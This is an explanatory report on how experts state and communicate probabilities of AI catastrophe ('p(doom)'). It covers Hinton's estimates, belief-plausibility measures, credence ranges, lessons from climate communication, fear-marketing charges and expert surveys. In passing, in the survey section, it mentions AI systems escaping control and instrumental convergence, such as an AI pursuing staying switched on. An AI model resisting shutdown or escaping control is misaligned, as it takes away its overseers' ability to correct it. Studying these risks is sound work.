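In 2024, Hinton's independent estimate, based on his own reasoning, was over 50%, and his estimate after taking other people's views into account was 10–20%. Listeners who want to compare experts need the independent figure. Suppose five researchers' own reasoning leads them to 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, an average of about 21%. If each moves halfway towards that average before speaking to the press, they will announce about 11%, 13%, 16%, 26% and 41%. The average is the same, but the highest figure is now less than four times the lowest instead of sixty times. A journalist who surveyed them would greatly underestimate how much they disagree.

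The adjusted figure may be more useful to someone who hears from only one expert, since it draws on many people's reasoning. But Hinton adjusted for the views of people he knows, and a researcher with different colleagues would arrive at a different figure.

Writers have quoted Hinton's two estimates separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives only "more than 50 percent", while Axios gives only 10–20%. Both quote him accurately, but their readers see figures that differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

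His later answers came with more qualifications. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), he defended Hubinger's 10% on the BBC in September 2026 but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He still thought it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%. He was more definite about timing, saying he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years but now thought it might come within ten.

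That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied in an interview with the *Guardian*, which the same site covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (roughly, "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang", 2026). He said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The headline still gave his probability of human extinction as 10% to 20%.

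If Hinton uses the number only to show that the danger is serious, listeners shouldn't read much into the difference between 10% and 20%, or perhaps even between 10% and 50%. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the careful distinction he drew between two estimates in 2024, but it explains why he keeps giving a figure he calls a wild guess. The car comparison needs a number because people know how they would react to a 10% chance of a crash but not to a "serious possibility" of one.

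### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability is a poor tool where ignorance matters more than randomness. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so they can be 1/6 confident of rolling one. Up to four sides could have a star, so rolling one is plausible to the degree 4/6. One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

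Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief* and the 4/6 *Plausibility*, terms he takes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. He describes an expert's evidence with a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't be, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N).

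Ignorance gets its own share because a lack of evidence for something isn't evidence against it. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports a Belief of 80% in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% goes to ignorance rather than to his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

The table applies the formulas to the die and to four of Lohn's hypothetical experts. The last two experts use the estimates of a real group of sceptics (0.1%) and one of worried forecasters (25%), but Lohn made up the triplets.

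| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Worried forecaster | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

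The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, but a policymaker should respond to them differently. The first comes from the well-informed expert, who has all the relevant evidence, three-quarters of which points to safety. More research would change nothing, so the policymaker has to decide whether to accept a one-in-four risk. The second comes from the mostly ignorant expert, who has hardly any evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out, so the policymaker has a strong reason to pay for research and perhaps to delay until it is done.

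The sceptic's and the worried forecaster's probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but their Belief in catastrophe is the same. They disagree only about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is. If real experts resembled these two, they could stop arguing about whether AI might kill people and instead discuss the reasons for thinking it won't.

However, Lohn's formula for probability ignores I, so even an expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], gets a probability of 1. Other rules are possible. If the mostly ignorant expert in the earlier comparison divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, their probability would be about 0.5 (0.001 + 0.498), and they would no longer agree with the well-informed expert.

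Combining experts' estimates creates more problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining weight represents ignorance for both, their combined Belief is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.8), because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither offers evidence against it. If the remaining weight represents evidence of safety, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.03 (0.15 × 0.2) and on safety with weight 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8), and contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 4.2% (0.03 ÷ 0.71). Yager's rule treats the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. All these methods assume that the experts have independent evidence, but researchers who have read the same papers don't. Lohn suggests another technique for such researchers,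 and acknowledges that having several techniques with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming.

He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". His practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't. Interviewers could ask the same questions, and listeners would understand the answers without knowing any formulas.

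These numbers would be easy to misread in a headline. If an expert had almost no evidence of danger, a newspaper could still print "AI extinction 99.7% plausible, says scientist". Most people would take that as a prediction, although it means only that the expert has almost no evidence against extinction.

One reader of Christiano's list set aside some probability for ignorance without using any special theory, giving 31% to doom, 36% to things turning out fine and 33% to outcomes that fitted none of their categories. Anyone adding this reader to a list of p(doom) values would have to choose between 31% and 46%, the figure for doom if the unclassified 33% is excluded.

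### One credence or a range

Philosophers disagree about whether people with thin evidence should have a single credence. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that they should often have a set of them. If a coin is biased to an unknown degree, someone might treat every possible bias as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance of heads. But that commits them to other definite opinions for which they have no evidence, such as that there is exactly a 10% chance that the coin lands heads between 40% and 50% of the time. Joyce thinks an imprecise credence is more faithful to the evidence.

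Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that rational people need single credences, because ranges permit foolish choices. Suppose someone's credence in an event runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers them a bet that wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, then a second bet that wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The first bet is worthwhile if the event's probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will want at least one of them. Someone with the range may turn down both and miss the guaranteed profit, because each bet is unfavourable at some credences in the range. Defenders of ranges reply that someone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both. Elga doubts that any satisfactory rule for acting on ranges would require this.

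Elga's argument is about how people should act on their beliefs, and it gives experts no reason to hide how weak their evidence is. Someone who agrees with him could say "about 10%, but new evidence could easily move me to 2% or 30%", while someone who agrees with Joyce could say "between 2% and 30%". Listeners would learn from either answer that the evidence is weak. The dispute matters more for judging a bare "10%". If Joyce is right, an expert whose evidence supports only a range shouldn't pick one number from it, which is also Moss's view. If Elga is right, the number can be accurate, but the expert hasn't said how weak the evidence is, which listeners would want to know.

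*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends ranges for most people, on the grounds that nobody should give a more precise figure than they can support. Some researchers already give ranges. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction from badly made AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

A range also needs an explanation, because people use ranges for different things and a listener can't tell which from the numbers alone. Christiano's 33% to 66% describes how much his answer varies from day to day. Hinton's 10% to 20% reflects what his acquaintances think, and Legg's 5% to 50% shows how little he thought anyone knew.

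Reporters seem to keep ranges more often than conditions or reasons, probably because a range is short. Axios printed a range for both Hinton and Amodei, but it reported Musk's "20% likely, maybe 10%" as "around 20%", dropping the lower number. The commenter on Carlsmith's draft worried instead that readers who see a range remember its lowest number. The commenter's example was a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%, although the commenter believed that most specialists put it above 10%. An expert who gives a range should therefore be willing to see either end quoted alone.

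### A statement that can survive a headline

If an editor cuts a longer answer down to one number, readers are often no worse off than if the expert had given only one number. They can be worse off if the answer contains a number more misleading than the expert's simple estimate, such as a 90% that applies only without a treaty, or a Plausibility of 99.7%. Before speaking, an expert can look for the most misleading figure someone could extract and save it for a written version.

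The figure is safest in the same clause as the outcome and the date, because a reporter is then likely to copy all three. Any condition attached to the figure should be one the expert thinks will probably come true, so that the figure isn't far wrong if the condition is left out. The basis for the figure can go in a separate sentence. Reporters will often cut that sentence, but people who heard or read the original will know what kind of number it was. If the interviewer still wants a single figure, the expert can repeat the range or decline, as the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda did when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he was not particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

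The following statement is an illustration with invented figures, for a researcher who thinks companies will probably build superintelligence by 2035:

> "If companies build AI far more capable than people by 2035, I think there is a 5% to 30% chance that it kills most of humanity by 2045. That range is my judgement after listening to colleagues who disagree with me, and nobody has measurements that could confirm it."

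## How duties differ with the speaker and the occasion

A professor, a chief executive and a film star could all say "I think there is a 10% chance AI kills everyone," but listeners would have different reasons to believe each of them. Some people therefore think that whether someone should announce a p(doom) depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. Climate scientists and philosophers have argued over a similar question about global warming since the 1980s, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on statements like this one.

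### Lessons from climate science

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles for scientists with uncertain findings: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as valuable in themselves and others only as means, and scientists may trade the means against each other. The 10% sentence is honest if the speaker is sincere, and it is relevant because few subjects matter more to an audience. But it gives a precise probability for an event without specifying a time period. The speaker describes the process only with "I think", and a listener can't tell whether the speaker would be just as comfortable with 2% or 30%.

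On this account, the speaker should add to the sentence rather than withdraw it. Keohane and his co-authors discussed the sea level rise projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Because scientists were so unsure how the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would behave, the panel published incomplete figures, which may have led some readers to underestimate the danger. An AI researcher who leaves out a probability because it is too uncertain could lead readers to make the same mistake.

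The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. As Figdor (2023) explains his view in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, the public learns from experts by assuming that scientists say something because it meets their field's standards of evidence, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Neither assumption depends on the scientist's private opinion. A spokesperson may therefore properly announce a panel's consensus that she personally doubts, but a scientist should keep quiet about a sincere belief based on unreviewed evidence. By this test, almost nobody should publicly state a personal probability such as 10%, because no field has agreed standards for estimating the chance of extinction through AI.

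John also thinks openness can backfire when the public has a false picture of how science works. His example is the 2009 release of private emails between climate scientists, one of whom wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) writes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that the emails contained nothing like fraud, but that many people judged them against a misleading image of good science. Similarly, if an AI researcher explains that their 10% estimate came from a hunch and some arguments with colleagues, listeners may decide that the researcher's technical work is guesswork too.

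More controversially, John would let scientific institutions make spuriously precise claims if these led people to true and useful beliefs. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. Hinton came close to it when he said his figure was not a prediction and was only meant to convey how serious the danger is. But experts can lead people towards the truth only if they know roughly what it is. Climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so they can simplify without changing the main point. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates of the risk from AI, by contrast, differ by a factor of fifteen. An AI researcher who picks a number for its effect is therefore promoting one side of an open dispute. That looks more like "wishful speaking", which John himself forbids.

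Moore objects that well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the experts and doesn't know about it. He compares it to the attitude of American doctors in 1961, when about 90% of those surveyed said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Figdor adds that people choose between competing sources, so honesty and openness matter most for institutions that can't count on being believed. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position. Many people already suspect AI companies of bad faith, so the companies' staff are badly placed to try well-leading. John's stronger point is that listeners may mistake an expert's sincere opinion for a finding.

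In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1988) wrote that scientists faced a "double ethical bind" between being honest, which takes a lot of caveats, and being effective, which takes media coverage. A twenty-second television spot could reach 50 million Americans but had no room for caveats. Heat and drought had just put global warming on magazine covers. Schneider welcomed the attention but feared that scientists would lose their credibility after one cold, wet summer. He had no formula for the right balance, but he thought that scientists who refused to try were leaving the job to others and would be partly to blame for the result.

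The 10% sentence is effective but has almost no caveats, so it falls on one side of Schneider's bind. His solution was to look for metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty. He described the climate as a set of dice on which greenhouse gases were replacing cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer might come from loaded dice or from luck, and people would have to wait to be sure, although waiting had its own risks. Hinton's car with a 10% chance of rolling over conveys the urgency, but listeners will probably assume somebody has measured the rate. In a 1996 reply to a critic in APS News, Schneider urged scientists who offer probabilities to make clear which are objective, which are subjective, and what the scientific basis is. The 10% sentence partly does this with "I think".

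### What speakers know and what they gain

None of these accounts covers who employs the speaker. The table compares five kinds of speaker by what they know that the public doesn't, what they might gain from being believed, and whether they continue the work they call dangerous.

| Speaker | Special knowledge | Possible gain | Continues the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | the research literature, but seldom unreleased models | attention, grants, book sales | sometimes, if companies use the research |
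| AI company employee | internal tests and how managers respond to them | a more important job, more valuable shares | yes, unless they resign |
| Chief executive | all of this, plus the company's plans and finances | investment, recruits, favourable rules | yes, and could change its course |
| Official | confidential briefings | powers and budget for an agency | doesn't build AI, but may permit or buy it |
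| Celebrity from another field | usually none | attention | no |

An academic without shares in an AI company has the fewest conflicts of interest but still has some, since conflicts don't arise only in companies. Tim Tyler's complaint in 2010 was about organisations that exist to warn of doom. Academics also tend to know the least about the newest systems. An employee knows more, but stating a probability conveys very little of that knowledge. Employees can tell the public more by describing what their company found in testing and what managers did about it, which only insiders can do.

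An AI company's chief executive has the strongest duty to speak. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. An executive who believes that and keeps building has in effect decided on everyone's behalf that the risk is worth taking. The public is entitled to the reasoning, including how likely the executive thinks the same disaster would be if the company stopped. An employee who stays owes a similar explanation but has less power to act on that reasoning. Either could be sincere and still continue the work, believing that a less careful competitor would otherwise take their place.

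Officials can make law based on an estimate, so people may take an official's personal guess as a sign of policy. Lina Khan gave her estimate of 15% while leading an agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, and she had no special knowledge of how AI systems might escape control. Schneider wanted scientists to tell audiences that the odds are a scientific question and that what to do about them is a choice about values. Officials have authority over that choice and can usually leave estimating the odds to named advisers.

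The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, as Forlini reports. Moore's account of trust gives some support to such appeals. He says people rarely judge experts on their own and take cues from intermediaries they trust. His example is ACT UP, the AIDS campaign group, whose members learned enough about clinical trials to challenge the researchers running them. A celebrity who has studied AI that closely can help followers who haven't. Celebrities who have only read a post can still share it, but they shouldn't add a personal p(doom). If ten famous people repeat Hubinger's 10%, the public may think that eleven people have assessed the risk when only one has.

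Experts can also speak outside their field while discussing AI, because nobody is an expert in everything that a p(doom) depends on. Christiano has said which of his figures relate to his job. Few other experts have done this, though it takes only a sentence.

### The fear-marketing charge

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) cites Reuters's reporting that investors would see the prospectus in late September and meet the company in mid-October, and that trading would begin just before the American elections on 3 November. Bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

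Critics think warnings of extinction advertise AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that they also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that they generate press and impress investors. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment, a charge that applies to researchers as well as companies. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, adds that such warnings help companies influence regulation. In John's terms, these critics all reject the assumption that experts speak because the evidence meets their field's standards. Climate sceptics reject it too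 when they attribute scientists' warnings to money or politics.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls these stories "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they ran companies, and in some cases before the AI industry existed.

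This is good evidence that nobody invented the fear to sell shares, but companies could still benefit from it. State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk without much harm to itself, because doing so set it apart as the careful company. Coxon himself had joined because of its reputation for safety. A company can benefit from hiring people who are sincerely afraid and letting them say so.

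But warnings from insiders can hurt their employers. According to State of AI, no bank selling a $2 trillion company would want a headline in which the client's head of alignment science says there is no plan. Anthropic also had to describe its risks in a prospectus, for which its officers and directors are legally responsible. Language as strong as Hubinger's would help hostile lawyers and investors betting against the shares, but if the company used much weaker language, its own researcher would be on record contradicting it. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) likewise treated extinction as a possible risk factor for Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings.

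Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning with few if any precedents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This was blunter than State of AI had expected, which was that the lawyers would present the danger as regulatory and reputational risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document. The company also conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. These admissions are embarrassing, but they also protect the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

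Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, ten weeks after the posts and later than planned. The company was valued at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because investors were also worried about an AI bubble and many other things affected the company's prospects.

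A motive for saying something reduces what listeners can learn from hearing it, though it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose researchers who believe in a 10% risk have a 60% chance of saying so publicly, and those who don't believe in it have a 20% chance of saying so anyway, for the publicity. A listener who initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be in either group should, after hearing the warning, be 75% confident that it is sincere (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2)). If both groups were equally likely to give the warning, the listener's confidence should stay at 50%.

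Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative because fewer insincere people would take them. Forlini thought Coxon had shielded himself from one criticism by giving up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. If 5% of sincere speakers would do that and only 0.5% of insincere ones, a listener who was 50% confident of a speaker's sincerity should become about 91% confident (0.05 ÷ 0.055). The gap between those two rates may be smaller in Coxon's case because he still held equity in OpenAI, which would also gain if fear of AI attracted investors to the whole industry.

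A sincere speaker can still be wrong. Lambert, who defended Coxon's good intentions, also wrote that people at the leading AI companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. An employee may have picked up their number from colleagues. Speakers can help by disclosing their employer and any shares they hold when they give the figure, and by saying how much of it is based on evidence that outsiders could examine.

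### From a survey to a short post

A survey is the easiest place to give a p(doom) responsibly. The organisers define the event, everyone answers the same question, and the published result doesn't depend on one person's fame. A respondent gains little by exaggerating. But the survey Alexander cites combined human extinction with permanent loss of power, so a journalist who reported its result as the chance of extinction would be wrong. The survey also shows how opinions are distributed but not why respondents hold them.

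At a parliamentary hearing, the listeners have to make decisions and can ask follow-up questions. Fischhoff argues in Issues in Science and Technology that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and don't know. He also warns that decision-makers may exaggerate their confidence to win a debate, or their hesitation to avoid responsibility. A witness therefore has good reason to give a number when asked, explain its basis, and say what the number would be under different policies. A headline can easily omit the explanation and the policy comparison, but legislators' staff can find both in the official transcript.

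Hearings matter more here than in fields where people can judge experts by results. Moore describes an argument that investors do best to judge fund managers by their yearly returns, because managers who must explain their strategy start choosing what sounds sensible to the client. A p(doom) can't be checked against yearly results. Moore says the same of forecasts of sea level over the next century, since waiting to see who was right would defeat their purpose. The public can only examine how experts reach their conclusions, and most people need someone else to do that for them, as happens at a hearing.

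A guest on a three-hour podcast has more time than a witness at a hearing to define doom, give a range and describe what would change it, but people may later see only an excerpt that leaves this out. Readers see the whole of a short post, but it has little room for explanation. Someone posting a p(doom) can at least link to a longer account. Schneider recommended this kind of arrangement, with editorials leading to articles and then to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them.

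### When a remark leaves its setting

Suppose an AI researcher tells a podcast for specialists that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, an hour after explaining that this figure assumes superintelligence and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Someone looking for a clip will choose the sentence with the number because it makes sense on its own, and people who see the clip won't hear the caveats. A reporter may then quote the clip, and a compiler may add the figure to a list of p(doom) values. The public can end up with an estimate the researcher never gave, even if nobody lies.

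Schneider's account of the double ethical bind was treated worse. He told the magazine *Discover* in 1989 that scientists who want media coverage "have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He then said that each scientist must balance being effective against being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both." In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted him in APS News as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which he had not said. Simon told the editor of the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied that the corrected quotation was still misleading without its ending, and that he had explained the context to Simon during a television debate months earlier.

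Under the argument from candour, speakers are responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen and easily prevented. By that standard, Schneider bears no blame for words Simon made up, but he bears a little for "scary scenarios", a vivid phrase in a magazine interview that an opponent was likely to quote alone. The climate scientists whose emails became public had even less reason to expect a general audience, because they were writing privately to colleagues. Hubinger was also answering a colleague, but in a public thread about human extinction that was already spreading, so he should have expected strangers to read his answer. A podcast guest falls between these cases, and should assume that any sentence with a percentage in it may be quoted without its context.

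Experts can speak to each other without treating every conversation as public. Researchers need rough numbers to find out where they disagree, and giving them up for fear of being quoted out of context would make that harder. They can reserve this shorthand for settings where everyone knows the definitions, and correct a misleading clip once they learn of it.

Interviewers share the responsibility, since many of these numbers, including Khan's 15%, exist only because someone asked for them. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. Jones rejects the warnings, but people who take them seriously have just as much reason to complain. Figdor describes science journalists as non-experts when they gather news but as experts to their readers.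 An interviewer who wants a p(doom) can ask what would count as doom, by what date, and what evidence would halve the figure. If the guest can't answer, the audience should hear that too. If the guest declines to give a number, the interviewer can ask for the reasons behind their view instead.

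## How reliable the estimates are

When an interviewer asks one expert for their probability of AI catastrophe, the answer may depend on the wording of the question or the expert's mood as well as on the danger. Surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same question to many people, so researchers can see how much the answers change with the wording, the respondents or the answer format. They can also check whether people who forecast other things well agree about AI catastrophe.

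### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The research group AI Impacts ran its best-known survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The organisers randomly gave participants one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

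| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 14.4% from the second row, but 5% is closer to what a typical respondent said.

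The answers in the third row conflict with those in the first. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity. AI could also do so by helping someone build a weapon, for example. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts got the same two medians from different people in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's probability clearly depends on the wording.

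Wording made a bigger difference to the forecasts of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. They conclude that if such small changes in wording matter this much, even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

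The survey has drawn several published criticisms, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation didn't mention risk, participants received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong concern to draw them to the survey, and their median was also 5%.

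This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it casts doubt on how informative the 5% is. Some of these people had chosen the option "I can't remember thinking about this." They had little basis for saying 5% instead of 1% or 0.1%, and may have picked a number that sounded small but not negligible. Grace herself says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and respond with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

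Later surveys have produced higher figures. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of power. In 2023, between 41% and 51% had done so, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 40–60%. The paper gives several possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI progress, respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for two more years. The results don't show how much each contributed.

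### Why AI experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating it as an agent that they may be unable to control.

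Although 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. An expert who calls the danger overstated may only mean that it is smaller than others claim, though a listener might think the two views incompatible.

Field also tested how well participants knew AI safety terms. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew less were also less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the research area that Marks leads at Anthropic, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

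Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people's views could also affect how much they read, since those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the arguments unconvincing may stop. The link is also fairly weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). When Field had participants read a short passage about AI, their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read.

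### Months of argument, little agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better forecasts, organised the 2022 tournament in which AI experts ended with a median estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters ended with 0.38%. Its research director, Ezra Karger, says in an interview in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the groups started at 6% and 0.5%. They then argued online for four months, and participants whose teammates found their explanations most useful won cash prizes.

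The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger thought this was a minor change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was too distant for a wrong forecast to be embarrassing. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

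Neither group was a random sample. The experts had volunteered for a long and demanding project. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' median estimate was higher than it would have been if they had taken part.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, initially gave a median probability of 0.1% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Lohn later used the starting figures for his hypothetical experts.

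The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the initial 250-fold difference is weak evidence of how widely experts in general disagree. The more informative result is that the difference hardly shrank, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds. The answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

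The two groups agreed about much more than a reader would guess from the sceptics' headline figure of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI would become that powerful.

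### Who was right about the near future

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
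| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but that doesn't mean their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate too. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner has a reason to expect any danger sooner, yet faster progress doesn't show what AI systems will do once they are powerful. The experts were also further off on some other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters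 did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change.

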